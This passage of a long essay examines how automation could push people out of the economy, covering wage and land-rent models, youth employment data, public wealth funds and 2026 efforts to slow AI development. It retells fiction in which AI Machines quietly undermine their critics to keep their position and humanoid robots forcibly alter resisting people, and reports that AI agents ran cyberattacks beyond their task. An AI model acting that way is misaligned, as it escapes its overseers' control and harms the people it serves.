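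But the model doesn't prove that a real economy would go this way. Von Neumann assumed unlimited natural resources. If each machine needed a kilogram of tungsten from a fixed deposit, the doubling would stop when the deposit ran out, leaving the factories in the same position as Dick's. Von Neumann's model also has no money that anyone can hoard. Because it describes an economy that already grows in balance, it can't rule out a slump before the economy reaches that state, when bakeries have lost their customers but haven't yet been turned into machine works.

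An economy with no final consumers also needs something to keep deciding to reinvest everything, for ever. Human owners normally invest to consume more later or to leave something to their children. This economy would need owners who value growth for its own sake, or companies like those in *Accelerando*, which grow without human owners. Von Neumann's proof does not cover whether such owners would appear.

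### The AI boom as a source of demand

Spending on AI data centres is the closest real case to the column in which firms invest. In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up only about 4% of US GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. Without those categories, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of about 0.1%.

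Household spending added roughly one percentage point to the annual growth rate over the same six months, and equipment and software added about one and a half. Together they exceed total growth because other parts of the economy, such as construction, shrank. A category that makes up 4% of an economy can supply most of its growth when the rest barely grows.

Economists disagree about how much of this to credit to AI. Furman's categories include ordinary office computers and software. He also noted that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown faster and made up some of the difference.

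The biggest disagreement is about imports. If a US company buys a $100 server containing $80 of imported chips and parts, investment rises by $100, but GDP rises by only $20 because the statistics subtract imports. Early in 2026 Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, argued on these grounds that AI investment had contributed close to nothing to US growth in 2025. He and Furman could both be roughly right, because American firms spent enormous sums but much of that spending created income in Taiwan and South Korea instead of the United States.

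On either reading, firms' purchases can support demand on a large scale for a while. The boom is much weaker evidence that they could do so without households, because American workers still had their wages and household spending kept growing. The companies building data centres also expect customers to pay for using them. For example, an AI company might rent the computers and process claims for an insurer, which gets its money from households with cars and homes. If those households stopped paying, the data centre would eventually lose its income.

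A test would therefore need household spending to fall a long way and stay low. The measure of spending would have to include what governments buy on people's behalf and what owners buy, since an economy that makes yachts for a few thousand families still depends on human buyers. Suppose this total fell from most of a country's output to a quarter of it, while factories kept running near capacity and output kept growing. If that lasted for ten years or more, longer than most investment booms, the objection that machines need human customers would be wrong. If investment collapsed within a few years of the fall in household spending, the automated economy would have depended on human customers.

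National accounts could show the fall in household spending, since they already separate it from investment. They would be less useful for showing whether machines had become buyers, because they record which company made a purchase, not whether a person or a program decided on it.

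## What people left out of the economy would live on

Even if factories can keep running on one another's orders, the people who used to work in them still need something to live on. In *R.U.R.*, Domin expects goods to become so cheap that nobody will need much of an income. In *Manna*, people live well or badly depending on whether they own a share of the robots. In *Accelerando*, the humans on Saturn live in comfort until their neighbours want the planet. These outcomes all depend on what a person's work is worth when a machine does everything better, and on what the pay will buy.

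### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

People who think humans will always have something to sell usually cite comparative advantage. Suppose a robot can bake 100 loaves an hour or sew 20 shirts, while a woman can bake 5 loaves or sew 4 shirts. The robot is better at both. But in the time it takes the robot to sew a shirt, it could bake 5 loaves, while in the time it takes her to sew one, she could bake only 1.25.

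If they agree to trade 3 loaves for each shirt, she can sew for an hour and get 12 loaves, compared with the 5 she could have baked. The robot's owner gives 12 loaves for 4 shirts. In the 12 minutes the robot would need to sew them, it can bake 20 loaves, so the owner gains too.

She does even better if there are many robots. Their owners will have some bake and others sew, which makes sense only if a shirt sells for 5 loaves. At that price she earns 20 loaves an hour. Restrepo makes the same point about countries. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country makes both goods itself, and its costs set the prices.

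Suppose a robot rents for $50 an hour. A loaf then costs 50 cents and a shirt $2.50, so she earns $10 an hour, the most she could be paid. A lower rent alone doesn't hurt her. If it fell to $5 an hour, she would earn only $1, but a loaf would cost 5 cents, so an hour's work would still buy 20 loaves.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that this logic holds for human-level AI because an AI's time is limited too. A professor can't teach while working on an assembly line, and a robot can't bake while sewing. The argument is right within its limits, and it explains why her wage isn't zero.

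### When land becomes expensive

So far bread has needed only labour, but it also needs land, which robots can't manufacture. Suppose her necessities take $4,000 of robot work a year, plus the crops from 0.2 hectares, which is about the world's average cropland per person. She works 2,000 hours a year at $10 and earns $20,000. If the price of robot time stays at $50 an hour, her position depends on the rent:

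| Annual rent per hectare | Rent on 0.2 hectares | Her cost of living | Left from her wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $80 | $4,080 | $15,920 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| $80,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| $438,000 | $87,600 | $91,600 | −$71,600 |

The first row is close to what American farmers pay for cropland today. Her wage stops covering her necessities when the rent passes $80,000.

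Robot owners might well pay that much. Suppose a hectare of solar panels can power ten robots around the clock (a guess, and probably low). Together they would work 87,600 hours a year and earn $4.38 million. Even if 90% of that went on building and maintaining the robots and panels, the owner could pay $438,000 in rent, over five times the most she can afford. Rents would get this high only once the owners had used up the deserts and other cheap land, which would take an enormous number of robots.

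Comparative advantage holds in every row of the table, since she earns more by sewing than by baking and the robots' owners gain from buying her shirts. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the general point that comparative advantage does not guarantee that the gains from trade will buy enough food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which we still keep for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

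As robots improve, the highest rent a seamstress can afford falls. If a robot learns to sew 40 shirts an hour, her wage drops to $5, and she can no longer live on it once the rent passes $30,000.

If she owned the 0.2 hectares, none of this would matter, because she would be paying the rent to herself. If she owned a whole hectare, she could lease it out for $438,000 a year and stop sewing. Restrepo notes that even if workers' wages fell, wages and land rents together would still rise, and he finds this reassuring because people own the land. People as a group would be better off, but a tenant would have lower wages and no land rents to make up for them.

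Domin ignores this problem when he predicts that everything will become cheap. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with one good that machines make ever more cheaply and another, such as land, in fixed supply. In this model, total land rent is proportional to the resources that the automated sector leaves over, so cheaper production raises rents only if the sector ends up using fewer resources. If the sector uses 60 of every 100 units and cheaper production cuts this to 20, the remainder doubles from 40 to 80 and rents double too. If people respond to low prices by buying so much more that the sector still uses 60, rents don't change. Song reports using AI tools extensively, including for the derivations, and notes that the proofs still need a final manual check.

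### Whether machines or wages win the race

Barnett uses a standard formula in which output depends on labour, machines, land and the level of technology. AI that can do any job counts as extra labour. Suppose the exponents on labour, machines and land are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and AI multiplies the workforce by a thousand. If the stock of machines stays the same, the wage falls by about 94%, because a thousand workers now share the tools that one used to have. If the machines also multiply by a thousand, only land stays fixed, and the wage falls by half. Technology that doubled everyone's productivity would then bring the wage back to its original level.

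The short-run danger in this model is that AIs multiply faster than factories and railways do. Barnett thinks new technology may well outweigh this for many years, since AIs would also do research. But he doesn't expect technology to improve forever, because even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people might still live comfortably on dividends, state payments or charity.

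In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine the race between automation and investment in more detail. They divide all work into small tasks, which machines take over in order of how much computing each one needs, while people do the rest. In their model, wages stay high as long as labour is scarce. Labour stops being scarce when there are too few machines to do all the automated tasks, so people and machines end up doing the same work.

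The threshold is simple. If 80% of tasks are automatable, labour is scarce only if there are more than 80/20 = 4 machines per worker. At 90% it takes 9, and at 99% it takes 99. Korinek and Suh start with 61% of tasks automatable and 4.6 machines per worker, so a sudden jump past 82% would cause wages to collapse unless firms had built more machines by then. They simulate several cases:

| What machines can do | What happens to wages |
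|---|---|
| Take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, for ever | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Everything, within 20 years | Rise a little, then collapse before full automation |
| Everything, within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Many tasks at once, then few | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |
| 1% a year, with land or minerals in fixed supply | Peak after about 10 years, then fall |

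After a collapse, a worker earns what a machine earns, which is nearly two-thirds below the original wage with Korinek and Suh's starting values. In the last case, wages fall even though machines never learn to do everything, because the fixed resource limits how many machines are worth building. Korinek and Suh also find that if machines automate research, technology can improve fast enough to raise wages again after a collapse.

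The model has a single household that does all the work and owns all the machines. When full automation comes, the household's wages collapse, but output grows by 18% a year, so it gets much richer. If a family owned no machines, its wages would collapse and it would have no income from machines to replace them. We can therefore use the model to predict when people will need another source of income, but not whether they will have one.

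Restrepo agrees that wages end up equal to the cost of the computing that could replace people, but thinks the transition could be gradual or abrupt. If computing power is the bottleneck, each job disappears slowly and workers have time to move to other tasks. If the bottleneck is knowing how to automate a job, the computing power is already available when someone solves the problem, and the people who did that job lose income suddenly.

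### The case in which wages rise

Pay can rise even when labour's share of output falls. If machines raise output from $100 to $150 an hour while the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, workers' pay rises from $60 to $75 an hour.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that wages in a competitive economy are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above this level in all twelve rich countries they studied, so more automation should raise average wages there. They also attribute about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

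The theory is sound, but the estimates seem to depend on the units. Leaving out a small correction, their formula for how much wages change when the labour share rises by 1% is:

change in wages = 1 − (labour share × ln k) per cent

Here k is the capital per hour worked, and a figure of about $220 roughly reproduces their result for the United States. With a labour share of 0.6, the formula gives 1 − 0.6 × 5.4 = −2.2, so a 1% *fall* in the labour share raises wages by 2.2%. (Their full estimate is 2.4%.) But if we count the same capital in thousands of dollars, k is 0.22, its logarithm is −1.5 instead of 5.4, and the formula gives +1.9, so a fall in the labour share would lower wages. Changing the unit can't change what automation does to people's pay. The choice of unit is apparently a hidden assumption about how well machines do the tasks they take over, which the estimate was supposed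 to measure.

Autor and Kausik also say that their result fails if the labour share falls because firms have gained market power. Their theory would predict lower wages in *Manna*, where Burger-G keeps the savings and every employer uses the same software.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a different reason for hope, at least for some workers. It argues that the real limit on growth is the cost of having people check what AI systems produce, and that an economy that skips the checking fills up with output that looks useful but isn't. If so, people who can check the work would stay scarce, though their scarcity would stop helping them once machines could check one another reliably.

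### Work that people want done by people

People may also pay for something because a person made it or did it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. When told there were 500 copies, they bid much less for the human print but almost the same for the AI print. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. This preference could preserve some jobs even if software did most of the work. A doctor, for example, might only deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient. Imas presents this as a possible scenario, not a prediction. He says the idea fails if customers' preference for a person is too weak or covers too few jobs.

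Even a mild preference for human work, such as live concerts, could lead people to spend most of their income on it once machine-made goods are abundant. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives an example in which people care ten times as much about machine-made goods as about human work, but each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. If there is one unit of human work per person, its formula implies that people spend 12% of their income on human work when they have 2 units of machine-made goods each, 52% when they have 5, and 99% when they have 10.

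Forethought doesn't expect this, though. People may invent new machine-made goods faster than they tire of the old ones, and land and minerals will stay scarce as well. Human work also takes up the customer's time. Someone with a limited number of evenings may skip a human play, even a free one, if the machine entertainment is far better. Phil Trammell, the other economist in Patel's interview, imagines a Mongolian in 1400 who predicts that machines will make horses, yurts and yogurt so plentiful that people will spend all their money on singers. Instead, people found other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers is still tiny.

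Past experience suggests that people would find new work of some kind. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* points out that new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines took over the old ones. It is unclear whether that will continue when machines can do the new tasks too.

Work that people want done by other people would also partly answer the complaint in *R.U.R.* and *Player Piano* that people lose their purpose. Restrepo ends his chapter on this problem. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the world he models nobody would miss us. But a good barber's customers would miss him, even if the economy did just as well without him.

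### What has happened to jobs so far

The most discussed evidence is *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations in which AI could do much of the work with occupations in which it could do little. It finds no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the least exposed. Since 0.89 ÷ 1.10 is 0.81, employment in the most exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace, and about half of that gap comes from growth in the least exposed occupations.

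The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap, and base pay has hardly changed. The pattern so far differs from the models, where automation mostly lowers wages, and from *Manna*, where the software starts with the managers.

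Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't show that AI caused this. The pattern survives when they leave out technology firms and allow for remote work and rising interest rates. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, was partly visible before most firms used generative AI, and is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring also vary with the method. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, which complicates the case that AI caused them.

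Fortune (2026) reported in June that the gap was growing by about half a percentage point a month. The August figures suggest slower growth, of four points in eleven months. The Fortune article also describes a long-running public disagreement between Brynjolfsson and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, whose models predict much smaller productivity gains from AI. Both could be partly right, which would be bad for workers. If AI replaces young employees while making firms only slightly more productive, there is little extra output to raise anyone else's pay.

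Imas thinks a slow decline may be worse politically than a sudden one. Telephone exchanges took from about 1920 to 1940 to replace their operators, although the technology already existed. The operators found other work, but mostly at lower pay. Governments respond quickly to a jump in unemployment, as they did during the Covid pandemic, but may not respond at all to people gradually moving into worse jobs.

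Economists disagree even about whether the labour share has fallen in the past. Autor and Kausik cite official figures showing that the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Imas mentions research finding that it hasn't fallen at all if the accounting rules are kept the same.

### Shares, funds and land

People who own part of the machine economy have an income from it, whatever happens to wages. Brain's Australia Project gives everyone inside it an equal share, but only people with a share can get in. In reality, the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the stock that households hold.

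Public wealth funds make every citizen an owner without requiring them to buy in. The largest is Norway's, which invests the state's oil income in foreign companies, bonds and property. It was worth roughly $2 trillion in 2025, or about $350,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, which is over $10,000 per person, but the money goes into the public budget rather than to individuals. According to Autor and Kausik, countries that get rich from minerals, and so need few workers, often end up under monarchs or oligarchs, with Norway an exception. It probably helped that Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969.

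Alaska's oil fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, and the 2025 payment was $1,000. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Unlike private shareholders, Alaskans have no shares to sell if their dividend shrinks, so they can only vote for someone else.

Proposals for AI go further. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a national fund. It would be financed by an annual tax of 2.5% on the market value of large companies, payable in shares, and a 2.5% tax on the value of private land. He estimated that within a decade the fund could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year.

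A fixed $13,500 would have supported the woman in the earlier example, without any wages, until the rent reached $47,500 a hectare. After that, the land tax could protect her, because its revenue grows as rents rise. If investors expect a 5% return on land, a 2.5% tax takes about a third of the rent, allowing for the fall in land prices that the tax causes. The tax on a hectare renting for $438,000 would then add about $146,000 a year to the fund, more than her $91,600 cost of living. A fund that owned only robot companies might do less well, since much of the profit in that economy goes to landowners.

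In Song's model, the share of a scarce good that a person can afford is a weighted average of their share of all the land and their share of other purchasing power. If the weights are equal, someone with an equal share of the land and almost no other income can afford about half as much land as the average person. But dividing the land equally would make access less equal if the current owners had little other income, as poor farmers might.

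National funds also leave out most of the world. A country with no AI companies could copy Norway and buy foreign shares, but it would need something to sell to pay for them. Ownership claims also last only as long as somebody enforces them. Barnett thinks people might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, and in *Accelerando* the people of Saturn own their homes under laws that their neighbours don't use.

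### What would settle the question

Several of these disagreements are about measurable things. The worst-case models predict that once machines can do all of a job, its pay falls towards the cost of the machine. The Stanford gap would be much stronger evidence for these models if it spread to experienced workers and to pay, and if it remained after adjusting for education and in national surveys. If young people's hiring recovered while AI kept improving, that would be evidence against them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already collects part of this evidence by tracking employment by age and exposure to AI.

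Researchers could test Imas's idea by offering customers the same service with and without a person and measuring how much more they will pay for the person. Imas says that almost nobody has collected this kind of data, and that economists also lack good data on which jobs are appearing and disappearing. Researchers would need to repeat the test as the machine versions improved, since people may value a human tutor less once the alternative is excellent.

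The argument about land is harder to test. Average wages could keep up with average prices even as tenants became unable to afford necessities, so a better measure is what the lowest-paid workers have left after rent, food and electricity. If that amount kept rising for a decade or two while machines did most of the work, Barnett's twenty-year scenario would look much less likely. This would not weaken his hundred-year scenario, which depends on machines becoming numerous enough to compete for farmland.

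## What drives people out, and whether they could stop it

Dividends, land taxes and public funds help people after they have lost their place in the economy. Whether people could have kept it depends on what pushed them out. One way to compare the stories is to change one thing in each plot and ask whether people would still be pushed out.

Without Dr Gall's alterations, the robots in *R.U.R.* would not have revolted, but they would still have put people out of work. If Matthew Sobol had died without writing his program, the firms in *Daemon* would have carried on as before. The managers in *Player Piano* face no competition, so managers with different preferences could have kept Rudy Hertz at his lathe.

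In *Manna*, a kinder owner would change very little. If Joe Garcia had refused the software and kept all his staff, each of his restaurants would have cost about $250,000 a year more to run than a rival's. If a restaurant sells $1.5 million of food a year (a guess), the rival could charge 17% less and make the same profit. Garcia would lose customers until he gave in or sold the chain. Firms that stay out of Economics 2.0 in *Accelerando* are in the same position.

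The cause can also change during a story. In *Manna*, an agreement among fast-food chains might have helped Jacob in his first year at Burger-G, but it would not have helped him in terrafoam housing, where a ruling class confined him.

### Machines that take over for people's good

Two American stories add a cause other than malice or competition between firms. Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in 2052. In each of the world's four regions, a giant computer called a Machine manages the economy. Human executives still run the firms, but they are supposed to follow the Machine's instructions. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small errors, such as a steel surplus and a canal behind schedule. Several of the people and companies harmed by these errors have ties to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Byerley concludes that its members are disobeying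 instructions to discredit the Machines, and he wants to suppress the movement.

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines can allow for disobedience like any other fact, and they have arranged for each opponent to lose a little influence. Asimov's robots obey a First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Machines have extended this law to humanity as a whole. They calculate that humanity would suffer without them, so the law has led them to take charge and protect their own position.

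Calvin sees no great loss in this, because she thinks people never controlled their future, which always depended on economic and natural forces. But people don't lose their jobs in a recession for criticizing the economy, and those who disliked an economic system could at least campaign to change it, as the Society was trying to do.

The humanoids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) are small black robots whose one directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They arrive in a town where a man named Underhill sells simpler robots, and they offer to work for nothing, so the wage for any job they can do falls to zero. They soon replace police officers and bank tellers, and Underhill's business fails. Then they forbid everything that might hurt someone. If people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains to make them happy.

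The humanoids' inventor, Sledge, is Underhill's lodger. Because an earlier discovery of his led to a war that destroyed his planet, he built the humanoids so that nobody could ever interfere with them or turn them into weapons. He and Underhill try to destroy their control centre, but fail because of this protection. Sledge had left out an off switch to guard against bad people, without considering that he might need one himself.

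Asimov's characters could presumably still turn off their Machines, but the economy depends on the Machines, and anyone who argues for turning them off tends to lose their job.

### Companies as slow artificial intelligences

Firms behave as if they had goals even when nobody directs the competition between them. Charles Stross offered an explanation in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He counts companies as "very old, very slow" AIs, and so dates the arrival of artificial intelligence to between 1553 and 1844. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang takes a similar view, according to Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017).

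The later date is the year in which Britain began to let people register a company for a fee, as a legal person separate from its owners. Stross points out that a company has goals and can outlast everyone in it. One company makes beer and another sells insurance, but each also has to bring in revenue, because otherwise it goes bust or a bigger company swallows it. He compares this with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI with the single goal of making paperclips, which eventually turns all the metal in the solar system into them. As a sign of the pressure, he notes that a typical company in the S&P 500 share index lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts less than 20 now. (That overstates the death rate if it counts firms that merge or simply drop out of the index.)

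Stross's main example is the car. A carmaker only needs to sell cars, but cars need petrol, roads, insurance and suburbs, and the industries that supply these lobby for laws that suit them. Road accidents kill about a million and a quarter people a year, though none of the companies wants the deaths. In the same talk, Stross dismisses the singularity and calls transhumanism a "warmed-over Christian heresy", so he isn't predicting the events of *Accelerando*.

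Unlike a paperclip maximiser, a company can't do anything without people. Its staff can refuse an order, its customers can go elsewhere, and a parliament can fine it or break it up. Other parts of the talk suggest how Stross would reply to this objection. A company keeps employees only while they do the job more efficiently than software, and it can replace any of them, much as a body replaces its cells. Even a chief executive has to go if he damages the business, as the film producer Harvey Weinstein did shortly before the talk. Companies have also spent decades shaping the law to suit themselves, and advertisers try to influence the customers.

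This reply shows that a company doesn't need any particular person, but not that it can do without people altogether. A hospital can replace one nurse who refuses to falsify records, but if all its nurses refuse, the records won't be falsified. Stross's comparison exaggerates at present, but it becomes more accurate as firms automate, because every task that passes to software removes somebody who could have refused.

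The car also counts partly against his argument, because governments required seat belts and crumple zones. Stross accepts that regulation is the usual way to stop companies from running amok. But he thinks it fails when the industry's own people end up running the regulator, which economists call regulatory capture, or when the rules come too late. The European law on website cookies, for example, arrived in 2011 but would have been useful in the mid-1990s. He admits that he has no answer for technologies that move faster than the law.

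### What would stop each cause

Each cause has a different remedy, and the remedy for one is often useless against another:

| Cause | Story | What could stop it | Why it fails in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | *R.U.R.* | Withholding something the machines need | Helena burns the recipe, and existing Robots last for years without it |
| One person's design | *Daemon* | An off switch that a living person controls | Sobol is dead, and an attack would erase the firms' data |
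| A managerial class | *Player Piano* | A law, or different managers | The voters' choice of President doesn't change the plan |
| Competition | *Manna*, *Accelerando* | A law or agreement that binds every rival | Each firm loses by holding back alone |
| Care for people | "The Evitable Conflict", "With Folded Hands" | An off switch that the machines have no reason to guard | The machines count their own removal as harm to people |

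Brain's remedy, shared ownership, protects people's incomes but does little to slow automation, because a Burger-G owned by its crew would still have to keep up with its rivals.

To see why competition is hard to stop, suppose two firms must each choose between racing ahead with a dangerous technology and slowing down. If both race, each gets 1. If both slow down, each gets 3, because they avoid the danger and share the market. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, each firm does better by racing (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1.

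A fine of 2 for racing changes this. A firm that races now gets 2 if its rival holds back and loses 1 if its rival also races, so slowing down is better in either case. Both firms then slow down and get 3 each, which explains why companies sometimes ask for regulation. The fine works only if it applies to everyone, and in *War with the Newts* no authority could fine a country for arming its newts.

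Governments have managed such things before. Stross mentions the ban on CFCs, the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. That ban was fairly easy because chemical companies had substitutes to sell and anyone with the right instruments could detect cheating.

### The attempt to slow AI development in 2026

AI companies have recently had to decide whether to hold back when their rivals might not. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the two-firm example, a firm that kept the old promise would get 0 if its rival raced.

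By September the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies have to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up, and that commercial incentives make the risks worse. He gave two reasons for slowing down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. He hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two.

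He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, permanently.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Governments seek agreement with other countries, including China.

The evaluators would deal with part of the problem in the two-firm example. A firm might slow down on condition that its rival does too, but only if it can tell whether the rival is cheating.

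Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man had backed the whole plan. Governments were less keen. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

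An agreement between companies could also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less because that is how cartels raise prices. Amodei had conceded that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Nine days after his essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described an antitrust suit claiming that the companies had coordinated to slow development, at the possible expense of their paying subscribers. The claim is unproven, but the threat of such suits gives companies a reason not to make a firm agreement.

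On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI.

Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. On 30 November Amodei published a sequel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks Congress for binding rules. He also describes what Anthropic has done by itself. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the sequel, gives the details:

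- Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and will wait longer if its security and safety work isn't ready.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model in research to make later models more capable.
- Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

Suppose a company trains a new leading model every 120 days and any wait adds its full length to the cycle. A 14-day wait would slow progress by about 10%, a 60-day wait by a third and a 90-day wait by 43%. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. The six-week delay is small next to Amodei's hopes, since it would take nearly nine such delays to add up to one year. It would still set back a company acting alone. Amodei says the American companies are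 rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had released new models in September and on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger still believes the company delayed something, because it had already mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. He adds that Amodei claims to have held back another model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. If so, that is what the two-firm example predicts for a company that waits alone.

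It is less clear whether anyone has followed Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. The site is hostile to Amodei and not a strong source. Release dates also don't show how fast Google is training its next model.

Amodei rejects the assumption that holding back must hurt a company. He describes a "race to the top", in which job candidates who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice tell the employers they turned down, which pushes those employers to copy it. If a good reputation added 1.5 to the payoff of a firm that slows down, slowing would give it 4.5 rather than 4 when its rival holds back, and 1.5 rather than 1 when its rival races, so nobody would need a law. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to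 set the example, and so speeds up everyone else. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". His request for legislation suggests that he doesn't think reputation is enough.

The race to the top depends on companies needing staff, which was also the best objection to Stross. Some staff do seem to be using the influence this gives them. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning shortly before the first essay, and Ya Libnan's reprint says that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models. Freedom Bunker repeats Anthropic's figure that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems. Writing code is only part of the job, but a threat to resign will have less effect if software takes over the rest.

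Opponents of a law distrust whoever would enforce it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. Capture usually means that a firm bends rules to its own benefit, and Anthropic might be doing that even if the danger is real. A threshold that exempts small developers would meet part of the objection, and Amodei does aim his rules at companies at or near the frontier. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control officials who could switch it off. Sledge had the same worry when he built the humanoids.

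On 3 December the White House and the companies set deadlines for the AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company should hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027.

### What would settle the question

Economists could test whether competition or managers' preferences drive automation by comparing closely matched jobs in firms with many rivals and in protected employers, such as monopolies and public agencies. If the protected employers automate just as quickly, Vonnegut is right that managers automate because they like it. If they automate much more slowly, the evidence favours Brain and Stross. Economists would need to allow for unions, which are often stronger in the public sector.

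Meeting the accord's deadlines will be weak evidence that rivals can slow down together, because hiring an auditor costs a large company almost nothing. A better test would come if an auditor or evaluator objected to a model and its maker held it back for months while a competitor sold something similar. If competitors then delayed their own models, under an agreement or a law, and this happened over several generations of models, it would be good evidence that people can stop this kind of race. If the company gave in once it started losing customers, voluntary restraint would have failed, much as it would have for Joe Garcia.

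Anthropic's decision in January about whether to start training may be an early case, if its evaluators publish the dates. Even a binding American law would not settle what Chinese companies do, and nobody has yet proposed evaluators that both the American and Chinese governments would trust.

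## How the stories reached AI risk scenarios

In his essays on pacing, Amodei worries that commercial pressure will make companies race ahead. Similar pressure drives the plot of *Accelerando* and the early chapters of *Manna*. Other writers have built AI risk scenarios around it, which are non-fiction analyses or forecasts of how AI could harm humanity or take power from it. Several of these scenarios read like summaries of the novels, but the resemblance doesn't establish that the novels inspired them.

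A resemblance is weak evidence, however. Anyone who thinks for long about firms replacing their staff with software will probably arrive at firms with no staff. Mapmakers have sometimes drawn a street that doesn't exist to catch copyists, because a rival could find the real streets alone but would show the false one only after copying the map. The equivalent here would be an odd detail that nobody is likely to invent twice. Few scenarios contain one, so most of the evidence comes from what their authors have said. From strongest to weakest, the possible links are:

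1. The scenario names the story.
2. The scenario's author acknowledges the story somewhere else.
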